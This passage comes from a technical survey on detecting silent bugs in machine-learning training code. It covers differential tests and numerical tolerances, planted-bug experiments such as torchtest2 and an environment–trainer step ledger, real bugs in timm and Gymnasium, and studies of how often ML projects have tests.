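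Some developers make this worse by running fewer inputs. When they set their own limit for the tests in de Oliveira and colleagues' sample, they most often chose 10, a tenth of the default. Even with independent random inputs and a perfect oracle, ten passes can't rule out a failure rate of 25% with 95% confidence. Hypothesis found new bugs in the algebra library SymPy after several million inputs. Most research groups couldn't run a training step that many times just to test it, but they could run a short function that often, such as the advantage calculation.

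Property tests also tend to run small pieces of code. Hypothesis developers collected 28,928 tests from 1,529 projects in 2026 and found that the average test executed about 30 lines of its project's code. Tests that small mostly cannot catch bugs that depend on the size of a run, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's memory failure on long rows and its oversized gradients on eight GPUs.

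## Experiments that compare an implementation with a reference

In a differential test, a second program supplies the expected answer, so the test can check a whole training step, which is usually too complicated for property-based tests or hand calculation. The main difficulty is telling bugs from rounding errors.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a researcher rewrites a model's layers to run faster and keeps the slow version as the reference. The slow version is simpler, so it probably contains fewer mistakes. Both versions need the same weights. Copying the weights from one to the other is safer than starting both from the same random seed, because the same seed may produce different weights if the versions create their layers in a different order. Both versions must also receive the same input, and the researcher has to turn off dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during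 training.

```
fast.load_state_dict(reference.state_dict())   # same weights
fast.eval(); reference.eval()                  # no dropout
x = torch.randn(2, 16, 512)                    # same input
torch.testing.assert_close(fast(x), reference(x))
```

This test compares only the final outputs. A more thorough one also compares each layer's output, the loss, the gradients and the weights after one optimizer step. The first value that differs shows roughly where the mistake is.

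The reference can be a published specification instead of a program. Comparing the TRL library with a specification exposed a bug in how it calculates importance ratios, which measure how much the probability of an output has changed since the model generated it.

### How a 1% error passes

The last line of the code above uses PyTorch's standard comparison. According to PyTorch's *torch.testing*, it accepts a number if

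|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

where atol is a fixed tolerance and rtol a relative one. The defaults depend on the number format. Suppose the right answer is 2 and a bug makes every result 1% too small, so the code returns 1.98.

| Format | Default rtol | Largest difference allowed at 2 | Result for 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000003 | fail |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.000013 | fail |
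| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.001 | 0.002 | fail |
| BF16 | 0.016 | 0.032 | pass |

If a masked loss divides by the number of all positions instead of the number of unmasked ones, it is 1% too low when 1% of the positions are padding. A test in BF16 would still pass with this error.

A more precise reference doesn't necessarily help. By default, PyTorch raises an error when comparing a BF16 result with a 32-bit one. If the tester turns off the data-type check, PyTorch uses the looser of the two types' tolerances, and the 1% error still passes.

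As in gradcheck, the fixed tolerance can hide much larger relative errors in small numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic the tolerance is 10⁻⁵, so a gradient that should be 10⁻⁶ could be eight times too large and still pass.

The programmer drisspg (2025) tried to find out where PyTorch's relative tolerances come from. He compared them with the largest relative error that rounding a single number can cause. The BF16 tolerance is about 4 times that error, the 32-bit one about 22 times and the 64-bit one about 900 million times. He found no good explanation for the exact values. They are convenient defaults, and an implementation can fall within them even if rounding doesn't account for all of its difference from the reference.

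A tester can run both versions in 32-bit arithmetic to catch the 1% error, but some fast kernels work only in low precision. The tester can instead average the relative error over thousands of outputs, which removes most of the rounding error but not the error from a bug that makes every output too small.

### Thresholds for distributed training

*TTrace* describes a tool that measures how much rounding error to expect in a particular model. It compares a distributed training program with a version that runs on one device, in five steps:

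1. The tool runs the single-device reference twice. The second time, it changes the inputs randomly by about the machine precision, which is 0.0078 for BF16. The resulting change in each intermediate value serves as a guide to how much rounding could alter it.
2. The user marks how the distributed program splits each array across GPUs.
3. The tool runs both programs for one training step with the same weights and data. It records the inputs and outputs of the layers, the gradients and the updated weights.
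4. It reassembles the pieces from the different GPUs, checks that none overlap or are missing, and compares the results with the reference. Differences above the thresholds from the first step count as possible bugs.
5. To find the source of a bug, it gives each layer in both programs the same new input. An error in an early layer then can't spread to later ones.

The first step relies on later layers treating a small change in the input much like a rounding error. The tool's developers support this with a mathematical analysis. They assume that a layer f magnifies small changes by at most a factor C close to 1:

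‖f(X + ΔX) − f(X)‖ ≤ C‖ΔX‖

The vertical bars denote the overall size of an array. The developers proved that a newly initialised transformer layer probably has this property. Under further assumptions about rounding, the expected relative error after L layers is at most roughly proportional to Lε, where ε is the machine precision.

For gradients, the error propagates back through the layers, and the bound for the first layer is proportional to C^L × ε. For Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, C^L is only 3.5 if C is 1.01, but about 160,000 if C is 1.1, which makes the bound useless. The developers therefore also measured the errors in models with up to 128 layers, and rounding errors stayed within a small multiple of the machine precision.

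The tool detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers had collected from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for training large models. It also found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. One of the known bugs stopped the optimizer from updating the parameters. Two others scaled the loss incorrectly.

Another known bug selected the wrong word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The loss took about 4,000 training steps to differ from the reference by 3%. Running the reference for that many steps took 6 hours and 40 minutes, while the tool found the bug in 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers but shrank as later, correct layers processed it, so a test of the final output could have missed it.

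These results provide less evidence about small errors. The two bugs that the developers plotted produced errors of around 100 times the machine precision, or nearly 80% in BF16. A constant 1% error is only 1.3 times the machine precision, so it would probably fall within the thresholds. The tool also calculates one relative error for a whole array, so if one of a million equal entries doubles, the relative error is only 0.1%.

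The reference must fit on one device, so researchers usually have to test a smaller version of a large model. Because the test lasts only one step, it can't detect bugs such as the optimizer losing its step count after a restart. The developers don't claim that passing the test guarantees correctness, especially if the model or configuration changes later.

### Compiled and uncompiled models

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, rewrites a model to make it faster. The uncompiled model is a convenient reference because it has the same source code and weights. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong outputs without an error message. One had prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

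They then ran five existing fuzzers on the 77 bugs that they could reproduce and match to a fix. A fuzzer got credit for a bug if one of its tests failed before the fix and passed afterwards.

| Part of the compiler | Bugs | Found by at least one fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operations into faster code | 33 | 17 |
| Managing memory | 22 | 6 |
| Recording what the model does | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |
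| Total | 77 | 26 |

Some bugs survived because the fuzzers compared the compiled and uncompiled models only once. In one example, a model should return the next number from a list each time it runs. Six runs should give 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled model gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, so the first four comparisons would pass. The compiler had reused an old version of the calculation even though the model's internal counter had changed.

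Most of the other bugs depended on unusual inputs or combinations of operations. The fuzzers missed 13 bugs that needed only a single operation, even though at least one fuzzer had tested each of those operations. These 13 appeared only with particular settings or extreme values. Memory bugs often required the program to create two names for the same data and then change the data through one of them. Testing the change by itself didn't reveal the problem.

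The compiler can also interfere with the test itself. It has wrongly deleted calls that set the random seed because it treated them as code with no effect. A tester who sets the same seed for both models may then get different random numbers and have to work out why.

Li and colleagues used a language model to turn the 116 known bugs into recipes for new tests, which found 23 more bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority. This suggests that past bugs are a good guide to where to run comparisons.

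### Comparing frameworks and devices

Other researchers run the same model in several frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. They create more test cases through model mutation, which changes a model's layers, weights or inputs. Every framework should still give nearly the same output for each altered model. These models aren't meant to be faulty, unlike the mutants in mutation testing.

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, found that existing tools for this kind of testing mostly reported crashes and NaN values, often the same ones repeatedly, and rarely reported differing outputs. Some altered models were so unrealistic that they failed for reasons unrelated to the framework, and making several changes to a model at once tended to cause more false alarms.

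Mu and colleagues also sorted 3,000 high-priority defect reports into 21 kinds, of which the tools could detect eight. The tools did worst on problems with training performance, such as an abnormal loss, probably because they mainly compare the outputs of models that aren't being trained. Across the study, the researchers found 39 new defects, and developers confirmed 31 of them.

A comparison between a CPU and a GPU is even easier to set up, but it has a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues divide silent library bugs into nine categories, and only one of them, wrong gradients, has a general oracle. Three others have a partial oracle, which compares a CPU with a GPU or uncompiled code with one of two kinds of compiled code. These comparisons can detect numerical differences but not other wrong behaviour. The remaining five categories, which include wrong outputs and faulty saving or loading,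 need a test designed for the particular function.

Their fuzzer found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, only one of which a CPU–GPU comparison could have detected. One function, for instance, changed a global setting when it shouldn't have, and would do so on either device. Twenty-three of the bugs had existed for more than three years. The fuzzer looked for bugs that resembled earlier ones, so these proportions may not apply to all silent bugs. But they show that code can produce the same wrong result on different hardware for years.

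### Reinforcement learning implementations that disagree

Reinforcement learning code is harder to test against a reference because training is random and small differences grow. Researchers often compare the final scores of trained models, but comparing the environment's records with the trainer's at each step would be more precise.

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five implementations of PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave all five the same settings and trained each on 56 Atari games, five times per game. The agent beat a professional human tester in 50% of runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines, but in less than 15% with RLlib and Tianshou.

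The three better implementations still differed significantly in nine games. The researchers found that Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two. They gave it the same limit, 108,000 frames, and trained it again. The table shows the average scores in three of the games.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
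| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

The change removed the significant differences in three games, including Atlantis and Double Dunk, but six remained. Differences in how the programs limited and averaged gradients didn't explain those six.

Some of those six differences may be due to chance. With 56 games and a 5% significance level, about three would differ significantly even if the implementations were identical. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference in Chopper Command, where two implementations scored about six times as much as the third.

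Baselines was the original PPO implementation, so a researcher might reasonably have chosen it as the reference. The researcher would then have blamed the other two implementations for a difference that came from Baselines' episode limit. Nor can a researcher tell which implementation is right from higher scores, because the longer limit more than doubled the score in Atlantis but made it worse in Double Dunk.

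Hundal and colleagues also took three experiments with another algorithm, DDPG, from an earlier paper and repeated them with a different implementation. In two of the three, the setting that the earlier paper had found best no longer beat all the others. The researchers describe these outcomes as flipped, but that setting tied with at least one alternative rather than losing to it. Even so, a paper that compares algorithms could easily mistake a difference between two libraries for a difference between the algorithms. The researchers found 23 papers that treated implementations as interchangeable.

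### When both versions are wrong

When an implementation and its reference produce different results, the comparison doesn't show which program is at fault. Agreement is harder to interpret because both programs may contain the same mistake, which a tighter tolerance won't reveal.

Engineers have faced this problem since the 1970s in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

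*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million tests. Each version was very reliable, but several versions failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict.

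Supporters of N-version programming criticized the result. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, describe the experiment as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The experiment doesn't show that a second version is useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Les Hatton also found that failures weren't independent, but concluded that several versions could still make a system more reliable.

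A differential test is also somewhat less likely to miss a bug than these failure counts suggest. It misses one only if both programs give the same wrong answer, or answers within the tolerance of each other. Two programs that calculate a loss incorrectly for different reasons will usually return different numbers. Two faulty graders are more likely to give the same wrong answer, because each can return only "correct" or "incorrect".

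Shared mistakes often come from an unclear specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* adds that programmers with similar training or the same reference material tend to misunderstand a specification in the same way. In machine learning, the two versions may also call the same library function. If two implementations of GRPO both use PyTorch's default standard deviation, they will agree on that calculation even if the researcher intended the population standard deviation.

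### When an AI model writes both versions

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce. A researcher can ask a model for fast training code and then for a slow reference to test it against. But the model may misread the specification the same way both times.

The closest evidence concerns tests rather than reference implementations. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) had models write both programs and their tests. When a model wrote tests after faulty code, it often repeated the fault in the expected answers. These tests had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than independently written tests. This fits the earlier finding that AI-written tests are unreliable when the model has seen only the buggy version of the code.

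If a model sees the code that its reference implementation is meant to check, the reference could fail in the same way as the code. Starting a new session with only the specification would prevent direct copying, but not mistakes that the model tends to repeat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to measure how often separately generated programs fail together. It covers 12 models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three ways of prompting, so it can separate the effects of each.

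Until there is similar evidence for training code, it seems sensible to have a different model write the reference, or to use an established implementation that people wrote. A few small cases worked out by hand, like those for the masked loss, can also expose an error that both programs share.

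## Bugs planted in models and training runs

Researchers who invent a new model usually have no reference implementation to compare it with, so they rely on quicker tests. They run a smoke test, here a single training step. They also train the model repeatedly on one batch, because a working model should be able to memorise a few examples. Then they start the real run and watch the learning curve, the graph of the loss or score over time. Two experiments from late 2026 measured how many bugs these tests miss. Gwardys planted bugs in models, and Gou and Lu planted them in the data that passes between an environment and a trainer (*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

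### Seventeen kinds of bug in 103 models

Torchtest2 is Gwardys's library of 18 checks for PyTorch models. The checks need only a model and one batch of data, so a researcher can run them before training starts. To evaluate the checks, he planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 working models, mostly from public libraries. This is mutation testing, except that it evaluates a testing tool instead of a project's test suite.

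For example, he left a layer unused, set the learning rate to zero, mixed up the examples in a batch or made a model ignore its attention mask, which marks the positions that hold padding. Some bugs don't fit some models, since a model without an attention mask can't ignore one. In total he tested 1,411 faulty models, and he ran four simpler tools on them for comparison:

- a smoke test;
- overfitting one batch, which a model passed if its loss fell by at least 10% within 100 steps;
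- the checks from torchtest, a library from 2019, which take one training step and then confirm that every weight changed and that the outputs contain no NaN or infinity;
- a training monitor, which watches 100 steps for symptoms such as exploding gradients or a loss that doesn't fall.

Some of these tools also flag healthy models. The monitor flagged 23% of them, and the 2019 checks flagged 18%. The 2019 checks require every weight to change after one training step, but some correct models start with layers set to zero, which block the gradient to the weights behind them. If a tool already flags a model before a bug is planted in it, flagging the model afterward doesn't show that the tool found the bug.

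Gwardys therefore counted a bug as detected only if the tool failed the faulty model and passed the same model without the bug. This rule cut the detection rate from 66% to 43% for the monitor, from 61% to 44% for the 2019 checks, and from 81% to 78% for torchtest2. As a control, he also planted a change that does nothing, and by the same rule torchtest2 never reported it as a bug.

### The main checks

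One check tests whether the examples in a batch affect each other. It replaces the first example with a copy of the second, runs the model again, and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. This metamorphic relation works for text as well as images because it swaps whole examples and doesn't need gradients.

Another check tests whether the model uses all of its inputs. For numerical inputs, it calculates how the output changes with each input feature and reports any feature whose gradient is zero for every example. To get a gradient, it first has to turn the outputs into a single number. Adding them up would be the obvious method, but if the model ends in a softmax, the outputs always sum to 1 and every gradient is zero. The check multiplies each output by a random weight before adding:

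s = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₖoₖ

Suppose changing an input raises one probability by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1. The plain sum of the probabilities stays at 1. With random weights of 0.5 and −1.2, the weighted sum s rises by 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, so the check detects that the input matters. Token IDs and attention masks have no gradient, so for these the check moves the values from one example to the next and tests whether the output changes.

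The library also checks the first loss value. An untrained classifier with C classes should give each class a probability of about 1/C, so its cross-entropy should start near ln C, which is 2.30 for ten classes. With their default settings, some torchvision models started at two to six times that value. Gwardys classed this as a questionable default, not a bug.

Other checks confirm that every trainable weight receives a gradient, belongs to the optimizer and changes after one step. They also confirm that frozen weights stay fixed and that the model gives the same output when run twice during evaluation. The tool reports near-certain bugs as failures and suspicious findings as warnings. A full set of checks took a median of one second.

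### Results on 191 unseen models

The first version of torchtest2 passed its own tests but failed 21 of the 103 healthy models. Gwardys traced these failures to seven problems in the tool, and after he fixed them, it failed only four. Because he had tuned the tool on these models, good results on them are weaker evidence. He then froze the code and ran it on 191 models from families it had never been tested on, which he had chosen before running anything.

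The table shows the share of bugs each tool detected on the unseen models, for 10 of the 15 kinds of bug that applied to them.

| Planted bug | torchtest2 | Training monitor | 2019 checks | Overfitting one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer never called | 94% | 87% | 76% | 0% |
| Last layer's weights missing from the optimizer | 94% | 87% | 76% | 2% |
| Learning rate of zero | 94% | 87% | 76% | 96% |
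| Gradients are NaN | 94% | 87% | 76% | 100% |
| Half of the input never reaches the model | 98% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Frozen layer still trained | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention mask ignored | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Examples mixed within the batch | 61% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Initial weights ten times too large | 16% | 29% | 3% | 0% |
| Dropout left on during evaluation | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| All 15 kinds | 78% | 48% | 40% | 22% |

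The smoke test detected 0% of the bugs planted in the unseen models. In the original 103 models, it had reliably detected one kind of bug, a loss left as a list of numbers, but that bug didn't apply to the unseen ones. It is also hardly a silent bug, because PyTorch raises an error when code tries to compute the gradient of such a loss.

Overfitting one batch detected bugs that stop learning altogether, such as a learning rate of zero, and almost nothing else. A model that ignores its attention mask can still memorise a batch. The test was also lenient, since the loss had to fall by only 10%. Gwardys recreated a real bug in which a programmer had mistakenly frozen a model's new output layer, and the loss still fell enough to pass. torchtest2, which by default expects the loss to fall to a tenth of its starting value, gave a warning. It is therefore better to require a loss close to zero,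 although this still wouldn't expose an ignored mask.

The figures of 94%, 87% and 76% recur because of the counting rule. For example, all three tools failed every model with an uncalled layer, but the 2019 checks had already failed 24% of the healthy models, so at most 76% of their detections could count. Without the rule, torchtest2 detected 83% of all the bugs, the 2019 checks 64% and the monitor 61%, so torchtest2 ranks first either way, though the size of its lead changes.

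If warnings also count, torchtest2 detected 90% of the bugs, including 70% of those that left dropout on, but 23% of the unseen healthy models also received at least one warning or failure. A new warning after a code change is more informative than one that was there from the start.

Fourteen of the unseen healthy models failed a check in at least one of three runs. Gwardys judged eight of these alarms correct, five wrong and one a side effect of shrinking the model for the experiment. Three of the correct alarms were for language models on Hugging Face that ignored their attention masks, so padding changed their predictions. One wrong alarm was for a translation model that randomly skips layers during training. The check ran while the model was skipping a layer and reported that the layer received no gradient.

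The tolerance caused errors here too. When Gwardys mixed examples inside an untrained DistilBERT language model, the outputs changed by only 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the check missed it. He added a warning for changes that small. On the image model LowFormer, the GPU's reduced-precision arithmetic rounded each example slightly differently depending on the other examples in its batch, which caused a false alarm. The change that removed this false alarm also turned three correct detections of mixed batches into warnings or passes.

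### An image classifier that mixed up its images

The check for mixed examples found a bug in GCViT, a published image classifier in the widely used library timm. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives every window a copy of its own image's global query, a summary computed from the whole image.

In the code, the windows are in order, with all of image A's windows before image B's. Wightman (2022), in *Global Context ViT*, made the copies with PyTorch's `repeat`, which goes through all the images and then starts again. The code needed `repeat_interleave`, which makes all the copies of one query before moving on to the next:

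```
q_global.repeat(num_windows, 1, 1, 1)             # A B A B A B A B
q_global.repeat_interleave(num_windows, dim=0)    # A A A A B B B B
```

With two images and four windows each, half of the windows get the wrong image's query.

| Window | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query from `repeat` | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Query from `repeat_interleave` | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |

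GCViT's prediction for an image depended on which other images were in the batch. Gwardys ran four images separately and then together, and the outputs differed by up to 0.01, compared with an average size of 0.21. For an ordinary vision transformer, the difference was at most 10⁻⁷. Using `repeat_interleave` reduced the GCViT difference to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

At the standard image size of 224 × 224 pixels, the bug could affect only the first two of the model's four stages, which divide each image into 64 and 16 windows respectively. The last two stages use a single window, and with one window per image, both functions return the same result. They also agree when the batch contains only one image, so a test that used one image would pass.

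Most of the other methods would have missed this bug. Any run of the model executes the faulty line, a gradient check would pass, and the loss would still fall during training. A differential test using at least two images could have found the bug, because *Image Classification using Global Context Vision Transformer* (Rahman, 2023) includes a separate Keras version that copies the queries in the right order.

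The function's name may explain the mistake. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.repeat* warns that the function behaves differently from NumPy's `repeat`, which would have given the right order here. PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026) lists a fix in timm on 13 October 2026, and version 1.0.31 followed on 3 November. Wightman's file dates from 2022, so the bug may have lasted about four years.

### Real bugs outside the model

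The 78% detection rate mainly shows how reliably torchtest2's checks detect the bugs they were designed for. Gwardys chose the planted bugs and also wrote the tool, which has at least one check designed for each kind, so it could find a different share of real silent bugs. His 95% confidence interval, 75% to 80%, accounts for the choice of models but not for the choice of bugs.

He tried to offset this with the two outside collections of real bugs, but only 3 of the 28 entries in the Stack Overflow collection and 3 of the 18 in the other were within the tool's scope. Of the 28, 13 raised an exception, 6 were questions, and 9 were silent bugs. The six silent bugs outside the tool's scope included a program that shuffled the inputs and labels separately and one that never reset its running loss.

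The other 18 bugs came from the work on TrainCheck, a tool that monitors training runs. Most of those that a tool testing only the model could not reach involved distributed training, compilers, data loading or hardware, such as data lost in transfers between GPUs. Across both collections, a model-only tool could reach 6 of 27 silent bugs, or 22%. Gwardys recreated five of those six, and torchtest2 flagged all five.

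### Faults between an environment and its trainer

In reinforcement learning, an environment such as a robot simulator receives an action and returns an observation and a reward. A trainer uses this data to update the policy, the model that chooses the actions. The environment and the trainer often run in separate processes or on separate machines, so a fault in the connection can change the data without raising an error.

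Gou and Lu built PlugRL, a protocol for this connection, and planted faults in the data it carried. They used the PPO algorithm to train policies for four simulated tasks: Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, with the previous step's value or with the value from another copy of the environment. Others rounded values to 16 bits, skipped steps or reported the end of an episode incorrectly.

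Each fault changed either one value in the whole run, 1% of the values, or all of them. On Pendulum, Gou and Lu also tried 0.1% and 10%. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for 900 faulty runs in all.

They then applied two checks to the learning curves. The gain threshold required the average return (total reward per episode) to rise by a fixed amount, 500 on Pendulum. The seed-spread check flagged a run if its final return was more than three standard deviations from the average of ten fault-free runs.

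When up to 10% of the values were wrong, the gain threshold caught at most 10% of runs on each task, and the seed-spread check caught up to 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the gain threshold caught only 33% to 48% of runs.

The learning curves missed so many faults because changing the seed has a large effect of its own.

| Task | Median change in final return from one wrong value | Standard deviation between fault-free seeds |
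|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher | 0.7 | 1.9 |

On Hopper, a fault would have to move the final return by more than 777 points to exceed three standard deviations.

A learning curve can look perfect even when training has failed. The best possible return on Pendulum and Pusher is 0. When a fault set every reward to zero, the logged return was 0 throughout, but the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639 on Pendulum and between −99 and −129 on Pusher. Both curve checks caught this fault on Pendulum, but a researcher who looked only at the final return might have accepted the run.

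### Keeping a record on both sides

Gou and Lu also tested a step ledger. One program records what each environment receives and returns, another records what the trainer sends and receives, and a third compares the records step by step. If, for example, the environment returns a reward of −2.3 at step 4,210 but the trainer receives 0, the records differ at that step, which shows when the fault occurred and which value it changed.

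Comparing the ledgers caught all 585 faulty runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher and correctly identified the first wrong value in each. The comparison found no differences in 81 runs where the data had crossed correctly. It also caught all 21 faults on Pendulum when the environment and trainer ran on different machines and only one value was wrong.

A perfect score is less surprising than it seems, because Gou and Lu define these faults as differences between what the two sides sent and received. The experiment mostly shows that the method works in practice with little overhead. On Pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time, and a Hopper run produced about 150 MB of records.

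The ledger doesn't help with mistakes inside the environment. If the environment calculates the reward with the wrong formula, both sides record the same wrong number. But the ledger doesn't need a fault-free run for comparison, which is a major advantage when nobody knows whether the code is correct.

Another check compares the final weights, byte for byte, with those from a fault-free run using the same seed. The weights differed in 888 of the 900 faulty runs. In the other 12, the fault had changed the last observation before the Hopper fell over. PPO uses the last observation only if the episode reaches its time limit, to estimate the reward that would have followed, so these faults had no effect on training. Gou and Lu recommend this check for changes that shouldn't affect the policy, such as moving the environment into another process. It works only if both runs use the same machine,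 because two installations of the same simulator differed in the last digit at the first step.

### A logging fault in Gymnasium 1.3

Faults can also occur after the data reaches the trainer. Gou and Lu found one in version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a popular library of reinforcement learning environments. The Farama Foundation released that version on 22 April 2026 (*Gymnasium Release Notes*, 2026).

Gymnasium can run several copies of an environment at once and restart each copy when its episode ends. In next-step mode, the restart takes up the following step, which earns no reward. In same-step mode, the copy restarts immediately, so the following step can earn a reward. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* lists the tool that records episode statistics as compatible with both modes. In same-step mode, however, the tool left out the first reward of every episode except each copy's first and counted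 those episodes as one step too short, probably because it treated the first step as a restart.

Gou and Lu demonstrated the fault with an environment that gives a reward of 1 on the first step, 2 on the second and so on, and ends after the fifth. The return should always be 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. They ran two copies for three episodes each.

| Episodes | Correct return | Logged return | Correct length | Logged length |
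|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode of each copy (2) | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Later episodes (4) | 15 | 14 | 5 | 4 |

The trainer still received the right rewards, so only the log was wrong. A step ledger can't detect this fault because the data crossed the connection correctly. Gou and Lu caught such faults by keeping a separate count of episodes, lengths and returns next to the environment. Gymnasium fixed the fault in version 1.4.

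Gou and Lu also list faults in the data itself that other people reported. One version of the Tianshou library dropped rewards that an agent earned while its opponent moved. PettingZoo converted some continuous actions to whole numbers, which would turn an action of 0.7 into 0.

### Judging code by its results

A researcher could reply that a fault in the code matters only if it produces a bad policy. The same experiment provides good evidence for this view. Gou and Lu ran each final policy for 50 episodes in an environment without faults. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. In total, 111 faulty runs scored lower than that, and the curve checks had caught 106 of them. The five they missed were all on Pendulum, and Gou and Lu couldn't rule out unlucky seeds as the cause.

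This is a reasonable defence of learning curves for someone who wants a working policy and can evaluate it separately. But the defence only holds if the final evaluation uses a correct environment. A researcher who doesn't know about a fault would probably evaluate the policy through the same faulty connection.

Three standard deviations is also a loose limit. If a fault lowers the average score by half a standard deviation, detecting it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level would take about 63 runs with the fault and 63 without it. Most research groups run far fewer. The four tasks also give a reward at almost every step, so one wrong value seldom matters much. If the only reward comes at the end of a long episode, losing it could do more damage.

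Even when the policy is good, the results are still wrong. Correct code with the same seed would not reproduce the run's weights, although different weights are not necessarily worse, since changing the seed changes them too. Faults in rewards or logging also change the reported returns, which matters most when comparing two methods. If one method used the faulty Gymnasium log in the five-step example and the other used a correct one, later episodes would show returns of 14 and 15, a gap of about 7% between methods that perform equally well.

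## Surveys of ML projects and collections of real bugs

Experiments with planted bugs can't show how much testing real projects do or which silent bugs they have. To find out, other researchers counted the tests in public code and collected bugs that users had reported.

### How many projects have tests

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), Wang, Yu and colleagues examined 9,129 open-source deep learning projects that used TensorFlow, taken from Papers With Code, a site that links research papers to their code. About 68% of the projects had no unit tests, which test single components such as a layer or a loss function.

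The true share of projects without tests is probably higher. Wang and colleagues counted a project as tested if any Python file had "test" in its name or path, but researchers often give the name `test.py` to a script that measures a trained model's accuracy. Of the 2,878 projects that counted as tested, only 15.3% used unittest, Python's standard testing library, and 9.9% used pytest, another common one. Far more used NumPy (77.6%) or TensorFlow (64.7%). Both include testing functions, but a script that measures accuracy would need these libraries too, so their use doesn't show that a project has tests.

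Most of the tested projects tested only a small part of their code. In 56% of a sample of 363 projects, the tests imported less than 30% of the source files. This measure is more lenient than line coverage, since a test can import a file and run only one function from it.

More than 70% of the tests were for layers and for utilities such as data loading. Loss functions, optimizers and activation functions had the fewest tests, probably because developers usually take them from established libraries. Half of the test files checked inputs and outputs, such as the shape of a layer's output. A shape check would have missed the transposed weights in gpt-oss-20b.

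A correct library function can still give wrong results if a programmer misuses it. One user's classifier for predicting match results always reported a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. The network had a single output, and the loss function applied a softmax to it. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the loss was −ln 1 = 0 whatever the network predicted. A unit test with one wrong prediction would have exposed the mistake.

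Projects with tests resolved 83.9% of their reported issues, compared with 61.8% for projects without tests. But the projects with tests also had more contributors, which could explain the difference. The study didn't measure whether they had fewer bugs.

### Why developers skip tests

*Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked developers about testing. Continuous integration means that a server automatically builds and tests the code whenever somebody changes it. The researchers invited 5,007 contributors from 47 machine learning projects, and 155 (3.1%) replied.

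The survey respondents are not typical of the field. All 47 of their projects used continuous integration, compared with about 37% of machine learning projects in an earlier count. Contributors to two libraries, scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers, sent 62 of the replies. Only three respondents gave machine learning research as a main role.

Most respondents (63%) thought that a machine learning project should have at least 70% test coverage. Another 20% accepted between 50% and 70%, about 10% accepted less, and 5% didn't mind. In an earlier study by the same group, medium-sized machine learning projects had 83% coverage, which is above the minimum most respondents set but below the 94% for other software of that size. One respondent doubted that coverage means much for machine learning, because different data can pass through the same function and only some of it causes bugs.

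The most common explanation for low coverage was that tests for machine learning code are hard to write. Respondents mentioned random results 32 times. They also said that tests need large datasets and GPUs, which many testing services don't provide, and that much of the code is temporary. Some gave less technical reasons. One wrote that projects "often care more about the ability instead of bug-free code", and another said that machine learning developers aren't good at writing tests.

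The technical reasons for not writing tests are more convincing for whole training runs than for the short functions where many silent bugs occur. Random starting weights make a model's final accuracy hard to predict, but they don't change the correct loss for four given numbers, which a laptop can calculate in well under a second. The complaint that nobody rewards testing is harder to answer.

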